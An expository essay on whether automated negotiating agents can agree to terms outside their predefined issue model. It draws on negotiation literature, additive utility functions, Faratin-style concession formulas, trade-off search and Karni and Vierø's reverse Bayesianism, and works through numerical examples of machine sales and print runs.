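# Whether automated negotiating agents can compromise beyond their specified issue model

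## What an issue model is, and what compromise beyond it would mean

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program, called an agent, makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The other side, the counterparty, may be a person or another program. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built such agents since the 1980s for purposes including buying and selling goods, coordinating supply chains and sharing out network capacity. Most of these agents start from an issue model, which lists the issues the agent may bargain over, the values each issue may take, and how much each value is worth to the principal. An issue model for buying a machine might cover only price and delivery date.

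People who negotiate often go beyond the list of issues they came with. A seller who cannot lower the price offers to train the buyer's staff. A landlord and a tenant who are stuck on the rent start to discuss who will repaint the flat. Can a program also reach an agreement that includes an unlisted term, meaning one that was not in the issue model when the negotiation began? If so, does that take a kind of judgement that no model could hold? The answers depend largely on what "compromise" means, since the word covers at least five different things, some of which are easy for a machine.

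### The parts of the model

*From Problems to Protocols* (Marsa-Maestre, Klein and colleagues, 2014) defines the domain of a negotiation as the issues and their valid values. A contract consists of one valid value for each issue. In a purchase, for example, if the price can be any positive number and the delivery date can be any date, then "90, on 1 March" is a contract.

Real domains can have many more issues. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, modelled how British Telecom prepared network quotations for customers, with agents for the sales, design, legal and surveying departments buying services from one another. The paper took the structure of each deal almost directly from the legal contracts then in use. Each deal had slots for the price per use, the penalty for each violation, the number of uses allowed, the start and end times and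 the way of reporting results, among others, and a department could not offer anything that had no slot.

The issue model also needs a measure of worth. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible agreement a number for how good it is for one party. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues describe the additive form as the simplest of the functions that express how strongly a party prefers one deal to another, and as the most widely used:

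$$U(x) = \sum_{j} w_j \, v_j(x_j)$$

Here $x$ is a complete contract and $x_j$ is the value it gives to issue $j$. The function $v_j$ scores that value, from 0 to 1 in the version that Faratin and colleagues took from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. The weight $w_j$ measures how much issue $j$ matters to the party compared with the other issues, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a firm is ordering a print run and will pay between 60 and 100 and wait between 2 and 10 weeks. It scores price and delivery separately, with each score falling evenly from 1 for the lowest price or shortest wait to 0 for the highest or longest. Price has a weight of 0.8 and delivery a weight of 0.2. An offer of 80 with delivery in 4 weeks scores 0.5 on price and 0.75 on delivery, so its utility is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. An offer of 75 with delivery in 8 weeks also has a utility of 0.55, so the firm's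 agent can propose either without loss. If the printer is short of time, the second offer may suit it much better.

The additive form assumes that the worth of one issue does not depend on what the parties settle for another, which is often false. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues give the example of a stereo system, where the worth of a tuner depends on whether it works with the chosen speakers. Richer functions handle this by adding a term for each combination that matters, and some can represent any preferences over the domain. But they are still defined only over the domain, so they cannot score an offer to install the system unless someone has listed installation as an issue.

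An issue model is used with a reservation value and a protocol. The reservation value is the worst outcome a party will accept rather than walk away. In a simple sale it is a limit price, and where there are several issues it is a minimum utility. The protocol is the set of rules about who may send which message and when. Some protocols rule out compromise beyond the model. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) points out that bidders in an auction cannot make counter-proposals or add issues, so even a very capable agent can only bid. A protocol also requires a common vocabulary. *E-negotiation design and engineering* (Kersten, 2021) stresses that negotiators and software need a shared understanding of the terms they use. A term that one side has just invented is not yet shared in this way.

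Someone has to write the issue model before the bargaining starts. *Negotiation among autonomous computational agents* (Lopes, Wooldridge and Novais, 2008) lists how careful human negotiators prepare. They define the issues, combine both sides' lists into an agenda, rank the issues by importance, and set a limit and a target for each. The survey also found that most artificial intelligence researchers had skipped the early part of this work and assumed a fixed set of issues and an agreed agenda, so people decided what the negotiation was about before the program took part.

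The record includes three kinds of program. An expert system applies if-then rules taken from human experts, such as "if the customer has refused twice, offer free delivery". A utility-based agent computes the utility of possible contracts and uses the results to choose its offers and decide what to accept. A language-model agent uses a large language model to negotiate in ordinary language. It is usually steered by written instructions, so its issue model may be only a paragraph of prose.

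### Positions and interests

Negotiation teachers distinguish what a party demands from why it demands it. The University of Utah's *Interests vs Positions Handout* (2021) defines positions as the solutions that parties put forward (the "what" or "how") and interests as the needs and goals that those solutions should meet (the "why"). For example, "I will pay at most 100 for this machine" is a position, and the interest behind it may be to avoid stopping a production line for a week every spring.

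The distinction between positions and interests matters here because an issue model mostly describes the positions a party can take. It reflects interests only through weights and scores, which don't include the reasons behind them. For example, a buyer who fears a gap in production will put a high weight on early delivery. An agent that sees only the weight cannot work out that a borrowed machine during the wait would serve the buyer just as well.

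Teachers of this school tend to use "compromise" for a rather poor result. Bargaining from positions ends in impasse or compromise and rarely in a creative solution, according to the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Focusing On Interests*. Two children who each want a whole piece of candy can split it, but both go away unhappy. In ordinary speech, the word has a more positive and much broader meaning that includes creative solutions.

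### Five things called compromise

Suppose a buyer will pay at most 100 for a machine and the seller needs at least 110. Price is the only issue in either side's model.

One side may hold a fixed position until the other yields. Suppose a buyer keeps offering 100 and the seller asks for 110. If the seller is bluffing, the sale goes through at 100, and people will call that a compromise although only the seller moved. Otherwise, there is no sale.

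Both sides can also concede on the one issue, price. The buyer opens at 80 and climbs, the seller opens at 130 and comes down, and a formula can set the pace for each. Much of the bargaining literature uses "compromise" in this technical sense. Lopes and colleagues describe compromise agreements as those in which the parties concede to a middle ground on some obvious dimension. This fails for the machine too, because the buyer will pay no more than 100 and the seller will accept no less than 110. If they split the difference at 105, each ends up 5 worse off than with no sale.

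When several issues are on the list, the parties can make trade-offs, each giving way on an issue it cares less about to gain on one it cares about more. Lopes and colleagues describe a sales director and a logistics director who disagree over two orders, for 10,000 and 5,000 suits. Sales cares most about speed on the large order, and Logistics wants to handle as few suits as Sales will accept. They agree on 10,000 suits in four weeks and a smaller second order of 4,000 in six. Both sides do better than they would by haggling over one common deadline. But the two quantities and the two dates were on the list from the beginning, so a program with good search and the right numbers could have found this deal.

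The parties may also change the list of issues itself by adding, dropping or redefining one, as when a sale turns into a lease. Adding an issue during a negotiation is called issue addition. Dropping an issue can help too. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings repeat a case of Raiffa's in which a police officers' union and a city hall discovered during their talks that both wanted the police commissioner fired. They quickly agreed on that and no longer needed to bargain over it. Lopes and colleagues use "bridging" to mean a search for new alternatives that satisfy the interests behind both sides' stated positions. Knowing why a party makes a demand helps guide this search, because it identifies an interest that a new alternative should satisfy.

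Finally, a negotiation can revise what the principal wants. *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) observes that many approaches give agents fixed preferences and complete knowledge of the possible outcomes, and that these conditions often fail. People adopt preferences to pursue goals, so discussing the goals behind a preference may change it. But persuading an agent does not by itself change what its principal wants. If the seller persuades the buyer's agent that durability matters more than price, and the buyer still thinks the opposite, the agent is now wrong about the buyer's preferences.

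Asking whether an agent can compromise beyond its issue model means asking whether it can change the issues and revise what the principal wants. Holding out, conceding and trading across listed issues all lead to a contract that was already in the model, with a numerical value.

Jennings and colleagues made nearly the same distinction in 2001, when they sorted negotiations by how much participants may change the deal under discussion. In the simplest case the deal is fixed, and a participant can only accept or reject it. With more freedom, participants can change the values of the issues, which allows concessions and trade-offs. With the most freedom, they can also change the structure of the deal by adding or removing issues, as when a car salesman offers a year's free insurance to clinch the sale. Each issue can be pictured as a dimension of a space of possible agreements. Changing a value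 moves an offer to another point in the space, and adding an issue adds a dimension.

Changing what a party wants has no place in that ranking, because it alters only how the party rates the deal. Jennings and colleagues treat it separately, under argument and persuasion. In their example, the car salesman convinces the buyer that security is more important than high speed, which changes the buyer's weights while the car and the price stay the same.

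Agents that can add issues during a negotiation, but only from a catalogue, are a borderline case. *Designing Responsive and Deliberative Automated Negotiators*, by Faratin, Sierra and colleagues, describes agents that both know the full set of possible issues in advance. They must keep core issues such as price, but can add or remove optional ones as they negotiate. Adding an issue this way can rescue a deal, but a term from the catalogue is not an unlisted term, because the designers had already thought of it and the agent could already score it.

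### The machine and the service contract

In the earlier example, the buyer will pay at most 100 and the seller will accept no less than 110, so no price suits both. Given these limits, two agents that can negotiate only on price make no mistake by breaking off the talks.

Now suppose someone mentions a service contract. It would cost the seller 5 to provide, because the seller's technicians are already in the area, and it is worth 25 to the buyer, who has no technicians. With the contract included, the buyer will pay up to 125 and the seller needs at least 115. Any price between those limits leaves both sides better off than no deal. At 120 each side gains 5, while at 116 the buyer gains 9 and the seller gains 1, so they still have to haggle over the price.

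A new term makes a deal possible when its worth to one side exceeds its cost to the other by at least the gap between their limits. Here the gap is 10, and the service contract is worth 25 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. It therefore creates 20 in value, which closes the gap and leaves 10 to share. If the contract were worth only 12 to the buyer, it would create 7, and the parties still could not agree.

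New issues do not always help. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) studied international negotiations in which the parties changed the set of issues. He found that adding or subtracting issues can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, shrink or destroy one, or help one side use power over the other. In the machine sale, a deal is possible if the buyer will pay up to 110 and the seller will accept 100 or more. But if the buyer then insists on a service contract that costs the seller 20 and is worth 5 to the buyer, the buyer's maximum rises to 115 and the seller's minimum to 120, so no price is acceptable to both.

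It is unclear who was entitled to bring the service contract into the negotiation. A seller's agent that offers it is promising the work of the seller's technicians, at a cost that appears nowhere in its model. A buyer's agent that accepts is paying 120 despite an instruction to pay at most 100, because it values the contract at 25, a figure nobody gave it. If the contract is really worth 15 to the buyer, the machine and contract together are worth 115, and the buyer is 5 worse off than if it had walked away. Jennings and colleagues note that unless the proposer can argue for the worth of a new element, the receiving agent generally has no basis for valuing it. They also warn that agents may argue untruthfully, and in this case the seller has good reason to overstate the contract's value.

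An agent may therefore be able to think of a term without having the authority to agree to it. The principal's mandate is what it has authorised the agent to offer and accept. In 2001, Jennings and colleagues found virtually no work on how a user could instruct an agent, including on how far it might go by itself. The buyer could ratify the deal afterwards, though the seller may not want to wait. The buyer could also have told the agent beforehand that it may go to 125 if the price includes service, but then service would have been in the issue model, and the agent would not have gone beyond it. Permission to accept any package worth more than it costs would keep service out of the model, but would leave the agent to decide what the package is worth.

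## Arguments about whether compromise needs judgement outside the model

When the seller offered a service contract, the buyer's agent needed a figure for what the contract was worth to the buyer, but its issue model did not contain one. Some philosophers and negotiation scholars think that finding such figures, or acting without them, takes human judgement. Others think the agent only needs a bigger model.

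### Compromise as something between people

The philosopher Martin Golding wrote in 1979 that compromise involves "a degree of moral acknowledgment of the other party". Menkel-Meadow opens a defence of negotiation with this line in *The Ethics of Compromise*. An essay on E-IR, an international relations website, also draws on Golding and explains that compromise requires the parties to reach a settlement and to reach it in the right kind of way. On this view, two programs that adjust their offers by formula until they agree have reached a settlement but may not have compromised.

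Golding's condition is a serious obstacle only if the agents themselves have to acknowledge the other side. A client who tells a lawyer to concede something because the other side has a fair complaint has acknowledged that side, whatever the lawyer feels. The same could be true of a buyer who gives that instruction to a program. Menkel-Meadow also places the main ethical choice before anyone picks a tactic, when a negotiator decides whether to defeat the other side or to look for a result that helps both. She thinks the second attitude treats the other party as an end and not merely as a means, in Kant's sense. The people who design and instruct an automated negotiator can largely make that choice.

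Sometimes, though, people value the way they reach a settlement as much as the settlement. Kirshner (2018) argues that compromise is part of what makes a loving partnership or a true friendship, and that a married couple who always made difficult choices by bargaining would be showing a warning sign. If each spouse sent a program to settle where they will live, they would miss something they needed from the discussion, even if the result was excellent. This is a good reason not to use an agent in a marriage, but it matters little when a firm is buying a machine.

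Other accounts of compromise require less of the parties. According to Zanetti (2011), two sides compromise when they cannot agree on a solution and continuing the dispute could have severe consequences for both. Each side accepts less than it wanted but keeps its own opinion of what would have been best. A utility-based agent can do this easily because it can lower the utility it will accept without changing its utility function.

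Some fair procedures are very simple. Menkel-Meadow cites the legal scholar John Coons, who argued that an equal split may be the most just result when there is no clear principle for dividing something or when crucial facts are missing. Any program can calculate an equal split, but it is harder to recognise that no better principle applies. The Loop's *For a fair compromise, don't negotiate, deliberate* argues that fair concessions also depend on what is at stake for each side, which negotiators have reasons to hide. But this concealment misleads human negotiators too, so it doesn't show that fairness needs a faculty only people have.

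There are also compromises that nobody should make. Margalit (2006) distinguishes honourable political compromises from rotten ones and uses the Munich Agreement of 1938 as a test case, asking whether it was a compromise and whether it was clearly a rotten one. The agreement gave Germany territory from Czechoslovakia, which had no seat at the talks. A model that counted only the four signatories' gains would have left out the country that lost most. A principal can forbid particular kinds of deal in advance, and a program can obey, but a list of forbidden deals, like a list of issues, may omit the case that comes up.

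Jordan, in *War and Peace*, makes the more sweeping claim that only people can make the decisions in a negotiation. He discusses software that drafts possible peace agreements for Ukraine and estimates how likely the parties are to accept each one. He welcomes such help but insists that the decisions call for prudence, wisdom, justice and moderation, which he describes as uniquely human. He also argues that no outcome is objectively best, since every outcome depends on how the parties weigh such things as national interest, fairness and human life.

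Jordan is right that the weights have to come from someone, and in an ordinary issue model they come from the principal. But that doesn't show a program cannot apply them well. He gives little argument for his stronger claim, that machines can never have the virtues. That claim also leaves open how much virtue a particular negotiation requires, and an agent that buys paper may need very little.

### Criteria that appear during the talks

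Kersten and Mallory (1998), in *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation*, make a more specific argument that does not depend on any special human virtue. They wanted to explain why people so often turn down deals that look better for them. An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no other agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. Some computer systems that support human negotiators check whether a pair's agreement is efficient, based on the preferences both sides stated beforehand, and suggest improvements if it is not. Most users who received such suggestions from one system, INSPIRE, declined to reopen their talks.

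Kersten and Mallory think many of these users may have been applying criteria that they had not stated because the criteria did not matter until the talks were under way. They call such criteria context-dependent, and their examples include fairness, time pressure, social status and empathy. A common alternative explanation is that these users made a mistake.

A negotiator may want a fair deal and know which issues fairness concerns, but still be unable to write a formula for it. Kersten and Mallory suggest that she may be able to judge fairness only when she has a particular combination of terms in front of her. Her judgement may also depend on how the talks went, including the opening offers, the number of counter-offers and the size of each side's concessions. For example, a firm might think 80 a fair price for a print run if the printer had come down from 100, but unfair if the printer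 had gone up from 70. The contract is the same either way, so a utility function that scores only contracts must give it the same score.

Compassion is their other main example. Before a negotiation, an analyst asks a woman about the issues, her criteria, the worst deal she would accept and what she will do if the talks fail. She answers honestly and doesn't mention compassion. When she meets the other party, compassion becomes important to her, and she makes a concession that breaks the criteria she gave the analyst, perhaps even her own limit. The analyst thinks she is irrational. People who know her well think she acted just as she should, and that following the analyst's advice would have been irrational.

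Kersten and Mallory explain why her friends may be right by citing Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory. He described an ideally rational person as someone who "has only one decision to make in his whole life", namely how to live. In principle, this person could choose a plan at the start that covered every situation that might arise, and every later choice would carry it out. Nobody can make such a plan, so analysts study isolated problems, such as whether to buy a machine at a certain price. They assume they can separate each problem from the rest of the person's life.

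Kersten and Mallory argue that negotiations rarely allow this separation, because the people involved share a past and expect consequences after the deal. They treat rationality as coherence across a whole life. Someone who turns down an extra 5 in one negotiation because taking it would be cruel may be coherent in this sense. She looks irrational only to an analyst who considers the negotiation apart from everything else she cares about.

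This is a strong argument against treating a short list of issues as a complete account of what someone wants, but a much weaker argument that no model could represent what she wants. Savage's lifelong plan would be a model, though an impossibly large one, and it would include what to do on meeting a desperate seller. A utility function can also score the history of the talks together with the contract, so that a price of 80 after a quote of 100 scores higher than 80 after a quote of 70. The woman's compassion also didn't surprise her friends, so before the negotiation began they already knew something about her that mattered to it, which the analyst hadn't asked about.

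The argument that still holds is that people cannot specify everything relevant in advance. A buyer cannot list every way in which a seller might turn out to deserve sympathy, and may not know how much sympathy to give until the case arises. This is a practical limit, but it still affects an agent that has only the model it started with.

### Adding the issue afterwards

Kersten and Mallory were answering a letter published the same year by Pekka Korhonen and colleagues, who also considered why people reject apparent improvements. Korhonen's group suggested treating outside considerations such as fairness as further issues in the negotiation. Once the model includes them, the deal that looked inefficient may turn out to have been efficient.

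Suppose a deal leaves a buyer and a seller each 10 better off than no deal. A computer finds another deal that would leave the buyer 11 better off and the seller 20. Both would gain by switching, but the buyer refuses because the seller would get far too much of the benefit. Now suppose the buyer's model also accounts for fairness by subtracting 0.2 for every unit by which the seller's gain exceeds the buyer's. The first deal still scores 10 for the buyer, but the second scores 11 − 0.2 × 9 = 9.2, so switching is no longer an improvement for both sides.

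If adding an issue to the model can always make a compromise efficient, then compromise only shows that the first model was too small, and never takes anyone beyond a model. Kersten and Mallory call this suggestion paradoxical because it can answer every awkward case. If negotiators may give any explanation after the event, an analyst can always add an issue that makes their choice efficient. The analyst can do this even without an explanation, by adding an issue that scores 1 for the deal the parties signed and 0 for any other, and giving it a large enough weight. This works for any deal, even one the parties picked at random.

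Every settlement is efficient under some larger model, so this cannot be used to tell a wise compromise from a careless one. Knowing that such a model exists also does not help an agent during the talks, because the agent needs to know which issue to add, and with what weight, before it accepts a settlement.

The reply does not defeat every use of larger models, however, because an added issue explains something when it predicts choices that the analyst has not yet seen. In the example, any penalty above one ninth per unit would explain the buyer's refusal. If the same penalty applies next time, the buyer should also refuse a deal that gives the buyer 11 and the seller 25 when the alternative is again 10 each. The model would be wrong if the buyer accepted that deal.

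Kersten and Mallory could answer that the penalty will change, because the buyer's sense of fairness depends on the encounter. A seller who has been generous all morning may get away with a larger share. The analyst can then add the seller's earlier conduct to the model and test that too. This will produce a reliable model only if people's reactions are regular enough. Logic alone cannot settle whether they are, and the answer may differ between a routine purchase and the sale of a family business.

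*Artificial Negotiators*, an essay from Harvard Law School's negotiation clinic, describes how a program might build such a model. The essay uses Richard and Daniel Susskind's term "AI Fallacy" for the belief that computers must copy human thinking to match human performance. Its main example is a job applicant who does not want to ask for so much money that future colleagues resent it. A program that has never felt resentment could still search records of many past exchanges, and might find that asking for 15 per cent above the market rate is usually seen as standing up for oneself, while 20 per cent begins to seem selfish.

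The program could also keep asking the applicant questions, such as whether she would give up $5,000 of salary for a fifth week of holiday. Her answers may change as the employer reveals more, and the program can update its model to match. This partly answers Kersten and Mallory, because a criterion that appears halfway through the talks can be added to the model then. They describe something similar themselves, writing that human advisers used to learn who the decision maker was and adjust the model accordingly, which could turn an inefficient solution into an efficient one.

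But here the applicant supplies the missing judgement when the program asks for it, and the program must also detect when to ask. *Artificial Negotiators* gives the case of a client who becomes very angry about selling an inherited family property. The anger may mean that the client badly wants to keep the property or wants to repair relations with the family, and these call for quite different deals. The essay suggests that a program could learn to ask more when a client shows strong emotion, but concedes that a confused or unforthcoming client would leave the program with a poor model.

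### Learning of possibilities nobody had considered

Economists formally study people who discover that their model was too small. They call the condition unawareness. A person who is unaware of a possibility has not considered it at all and so leaves it out of their calculations, whereas someone who is uncertain about rain has given it a probability.

Under Bayes's rule, the usual rule for learning, new information rules out some possibilities and the remaining ones share the probability. A possibility that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, and one that is missing from the list cannot be added. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, sought a rule for cases where the list grows. One of their examples is Columbus, who could foresee drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not discovering a new continent.

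Their theory starts from the acts a person could choose and the consequences those acts could have. A "state" specifies which consequence each act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If the person learns of a third consequence, there are nine. If the person instead learns of a third act, there are eight, because each of the four old states splits in two according to which consequence the new act would lead to.

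When the person learns of a new consequence, the old states keep their relative probabilities. Writing $\pi_0$ for the probabilities before the discovery and $\pi_1$ for those afterwards, the rule for any two old states $s$ and $s'$ that the person thought possible is:

$$\frac{\pi_0(s)}{\pi_0(s')} = \frac{\pi_1(s)}{\pi_1(s')}$$

In a simplified version of the machine example, buying the machine is the only act. The buyer's agent expects no fault in the first year with probability 0.6, a minor fault with probability 0.3 and a major fault with probability 0.1. It then learns that the manufacturer may withdraw the software that the machine needs, a possibility it had never considered. If the agent gives this a probability of 0.2, the other three outcomes must share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions, which makes them 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. No fault is still twice as likely as a minor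 fault, which is still three times as likely as a major one.

The rule does not determine the 0.2. If the agent had chosen 0.5 instead, the probabilities of the old possibilities would have become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which are also in the right proportions. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events. They do not regard this as a special weakness, since ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify what probabilities to start with either. In both theories, the probabilities come from the choices a person is disposed to make.

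A service contract is more like a new act, because the buyer can now buy the machine with or without service. Suppose a major fault would cost the buyer 250, and the buyer's own staff can deal with minor ones. The probability of a major fault without service was 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 under Karni and Vierø's rule for new acts. But that state now splits into one where the technicians would prevent the fault and one where it would happen anyway.

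If the technicians would prevent every major fault, the contract saves the buyer 0.1 × 250 = 25 on average. If they would prevent only six in ten, it saves 0.06 × 250 = 15. Both figures are consistent with the rule, but at the earlier price of 120 for the package, the buyer gains in the first case and loses in the second. The agent therefore cannot determine whether to sign from its old beliefs, even when it updates them exactly as the theory requires.

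A new consequence leaves a similar gap in the utilities. The theory keeps the utilities of old consequences, but the utilities of new ones have to come from the person's preferences in the enlarged situation. An agent bargaining for someone else has no such preferences of its own, so it has to ask its principal, infer the principal's preferences from something they have said or done, or guess.

The theory also assumes that discovering something new does not change how a person ranks gambles among the old consequences. This assumption seems to fail in the story of the compassionate negotiator, who ranks the old deals differently once she has met the other party. An analyst could protect it by describing the consequences in more detail, so that "paying 90" and "paying 90 to a seller who will be ruined" count as different, but the second is then a new consequence, and its utility is again unknown.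 *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) reports that one experiment could not reject the assumption, while another found that people's attitudes to risk changed after they had worked with incomplete knowledge of the possibilities. The researchers who ran the first experiment suspect that participants in the second still expected surprises, so their attitude to the unknown may have changed rather than their attitude to risk.

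Later work has made the updating rule more general. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) shows that the rule still holds under weaker assumptions than those of expected utility theory. Valenzuela-Stookey extends it to discoveries that also rule out something the person had thought possible. But both results concern how to revise beliefs, so the buyer's agent would still lack a value for the service contract.

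*Awareness of Unawareness* comes closer to the agent's problem because it deals with people who expect surprises. It assigns a utility to an added consequence called "none of the above", which is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone who finds it exciting. The example is a choice between an old medicine and a new one that may have unforeseen side effects. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine works with probability 0.65. The new one works with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and does something unforeseen with probability 0.1. A patient who values the unforeseen at −1 scores the new medicine at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and stays with the old one, while a patient who values it at 0.5 scores the new medicine at 0.75 and switches.

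A principal could give an agent a number like this, which would make the agent more or less likely to accept unfamiliar deals, but the same number would apply to everything unforeseen. Once the seller has described a service contract, the contract is no longer "none of the above", and the agent needs a value for that specific contract.

Most unlisted terms are already familiar. Everyone in the machine trade knows what a service contract is, but the buyer did not list it. Karni and Vierø also discuss this case, in which people facing a particular decision consider a "small world" of relevant acts and consequences and may leave out something they know well. Being reminded of it resembles discovering it, but differs in a way that is important for an agent, because the principal may already have a clear opinion about it.

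### Three meanings of "cannot"

People who say that an agent cannot compromise beyond its issue model may mean that it cannot represent a new term, that it cannot determine what the term is worth to its principal, or that it is not entitled to decide. An agent can have any one of these limitations without the others.

If the negotiation software accepts only a price and a delivery date, the agent cannot include service in an offer, even if the buyer has told it what service is worth and authorised payment for it. This limit comes from designing the program with fixed slots. A language-model agent can write "with two years' service" as easily as it can write a price. None of the arguments in this section shows that every possible agent must have this limit.

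Suppose the agent can write anything and has permission to accept any package worth more than it costs, but nobody has told it what service is worth. Kersten and Mallory's examples and the arithmetic of reverse Bayesianism give good reason to think that an agent often cannot work out this value from its original model. It may still be able to find out from records of what the buyer paid for repairs last year, or by asking. If the buyer has not yet formed a view, though, there may be nothing to find out until someone asks.

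Finally, the agent may be able to write the term and value it, but still be under the buyer's original instruction to pay no more than 100. It then has no right to sign at 120, and neither would a human purchasing clerk with the same instruction, however skilled. Better software would not change this, because only the buyer can extend the agent's authority. Jordan's insistence that people must make the decisions is most persuasive as a claim about who is entitled to decide, which does not depend on whether machines can be prudent.

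## From fixed positions to bargaining over listed issues

An expert system that holds a fixed position has very little room for compromise. Suppose the firm that is ordering a print run gives its buying program four rules:

1. If the price is at most 80 and delivery takes at most 6 weeks, accept.
2. If the price is above 80, refuse and repeat the demand for 80 in 6 weeks.
3. If delivery takes more than 6 weeks, refuse and repeat the same demand.
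4. If the printer has refused three times, end the talks.

The printer offers to deliver in 2 weeks for 81. The program rejects the offer under Rule 2. But the firm's utility function, which weights price at 0.8 and delivery at 0.2, gives this offer 0.58 and the firm's own demand 0.50, so the program has rejected a better deal than the one it demanded. It can't detect this because its rules only classify offers as acceptable or unacceptable.

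A programmer can add a fifth rule, which the program checks first: if the printer has refused twice and can deliver within 3 weeks, accept a price of up to 84. The program will now concede, but only in the case the programmer thought of. It accepts 84 in 3 weeks, which has a utility of 0.495, but still refuses 82 in 4 weeks, which has a higher utility of 0.51.

To make concessions, an agent needs a rule for lowering its demands as well as a utility function. ANAC's *HAN 2026 Template Documentation*, written for entrants to a yearly negotiation tournament, includes a sample agent that always proposes the best outcome for itself and accepts anything with a utility above 0.8. This agent can calculate the exact utility of every offer, but its own proposals never change.

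### Conceding by formula

Faratin and colleagues published a well-known rule of this kind in 1998. For a single issue such as price, someone gives the agent an opening value, a limit and a deadline. When an offer arrives, the agent works out what it would propose next. If the offer is better for it than that proposal, it accepts; otherwise it sends the proposal. It breaks off once the deadline has passed. An agent can therefore accept a price on Friday that it refused on Monday, only because its next proposal has moved closer to its limit.

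A buyer's proposal at time $t$ is:

$$\text{offer} = \text{min} + a(t)\,(\text{max} - \text{min}), \qquad a(t) = k + (1-k)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/b}$$

Here min and max are the ends of the buyer's price range, and $T$ is the deadline. The constant $k$ sets how far into the range the buyer opens, and $b$ sets how soon it concedes. For example, a buyer with a minimum of 80, a maximum of 100, $k = 0$ and a deadline of 10 has used half its time at $t = 5$. If $b = 1$, then $a(t)$ is 0.5 and the offer is 90. If $b = 0.2$, the exponent is 5, so $a(t)$ is about 0.03 and the offer is about 80.6. If $b = 5$, the exponent is 0.2, so $a(t)$ is about 0.87 and the offer is about 97.4.

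| Time | $b = 0.2$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 80.6 | 90.0 | 97.4 |
| 9 | 91.8 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Faratin and colleagues call the slow kind of agent, with $b$ below 1, "Boulware" and the fast kind "Conceder".

Suppose the buyer uses $b = 1$ and meets a seller who opens at 130, will go down to 90 and also concedes evenly. The buyer makes offers at even times and the seller at odd ones. At time 7 the seller asks for 102, and the buyer refuses because it is about to offer 96. At time 8 the buyer makes that offer, and the seller accepts because its own next demand would have been 94. If the seller had used $b = 0.2$, its next demand would have been about 106, and it would have refused the offer.

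If the seller instead needs at least 110, the two agents will concede steadily for ten rounds and still be 10 apart. Every column of the table ends at 100, and so would a column for any other value of $b$, because $b$ affects only how early the buyer gets close to its limit. Faratin and colleagues accept that an agent may not know at the outset whether any agreement is possible.

Their other tactics have the same restriction. Some depend on a resource other than time, so that an agent concedes more slowly when it is talking to many sellers at once. Others copy the counterparty, for instance by matching the percentage of its last concession. An agent can also mix tactics. If its time rule gives 92, its imitation rule gives 88 and the time rule has three times the weight, it offers 91. But the imitation formulas restrict results to the agent's own range, and a weighted average of numbers between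 80 and 100 is also between 80 and 100, so the buyer never goes past its limit, however generous the seller is.

Delay may also make a deal less valuable to an agent. In *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2004), the buyer's utility is the gap between its limit and the price, multiplied by a discount factor for each period that passes. A buyer with a limit of 100 might choose between paying 90 at time 5 and 88 at time 8. With a factor of 0.95, the later deal is slightly better, at 8.0 against 7.7. With a factor of 0.9, the earlier deal is better, at 5.9 against 5.2. Impatience can therefore change which deal an agent prefers within the zone of agreement, which runs from the seller's limit to the buyer's. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, no price is acceptable to both, whatever the discount factor.

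### Trading one issue against another

Conceding on price alone is also wasteful when the parties care about different things. An agent that lowers its own utility does not necessarily raise the other side's. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Negotiation Trade-Offs*, therefore designed an agent that holds its own utility constant and looks for the offer at that level that the other side is most likely to accept.

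The agent has no access to the counterparty's utility function, so it uses the counterparty's last offer as a guide. It starts from that offer and moves in steps towards the set of contracts that are worth as much to it as its own last proposal. At each step it generates random contracts that are slightly better for itself and keeps the one most similar to the counterparty's offer. Its similarity measure gives more weight to the issues it estimates are important to the counterparty.

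In the print-run example, the firm has proposed a price of 80 with delivery in 4 weeks, which gives it a utility of 0.55, and the printer has asked for 90 in 9 weeks. A contract at 75 in 8 weeks would also give the firm 0.55. Suppose the printer puts a weight of 0.2 on price and 0.8 on time. Similarity on each issue can be calculated as 1 minus the difference between the offers divided by the issue's range, which is 40 for price and 8 weeks for delivery. If the agent uses the printer's actual weights, the first contract has a similarity of 0.45 to the printer's offer and the second has 0.825, so the agent proposes the second. This raises the printer's utility from 0.3 to 0.675 and leaves the firm's at 0.55.

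If the agent doesn't know the printer's weights and treats the issues as equally important, it still rates the second contract higher, by 0.75 to 0.56. But if it wrongly gives price a weight of 0.9, it rates the first higher, by 0.71 to 0.65, so the trade doesn't happen.

Faratin and colleagues found much the same in simulations with four issues: price, quality, time and penalty. When the agent searched widely enough, giving it only the order of the counterparty's priorities worked about as well as giving it the exact weights. When the weights were misleading, the agent made offers that were significantly worse for the counterparty. They recommend equal weights for an agent that has no information about the counterparty's priorities.

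They also let agents bargain until the negotiation ended. Two agents that kept trading until the talks stalled, and only then conceded a little, came close to a Pareto-efficient deal. Two agents that chose at random between trading and conceding did worst, with a combined utility of 0.99, compared with 1.27 for a pair that came second. The best pair also exchanged the most messages.

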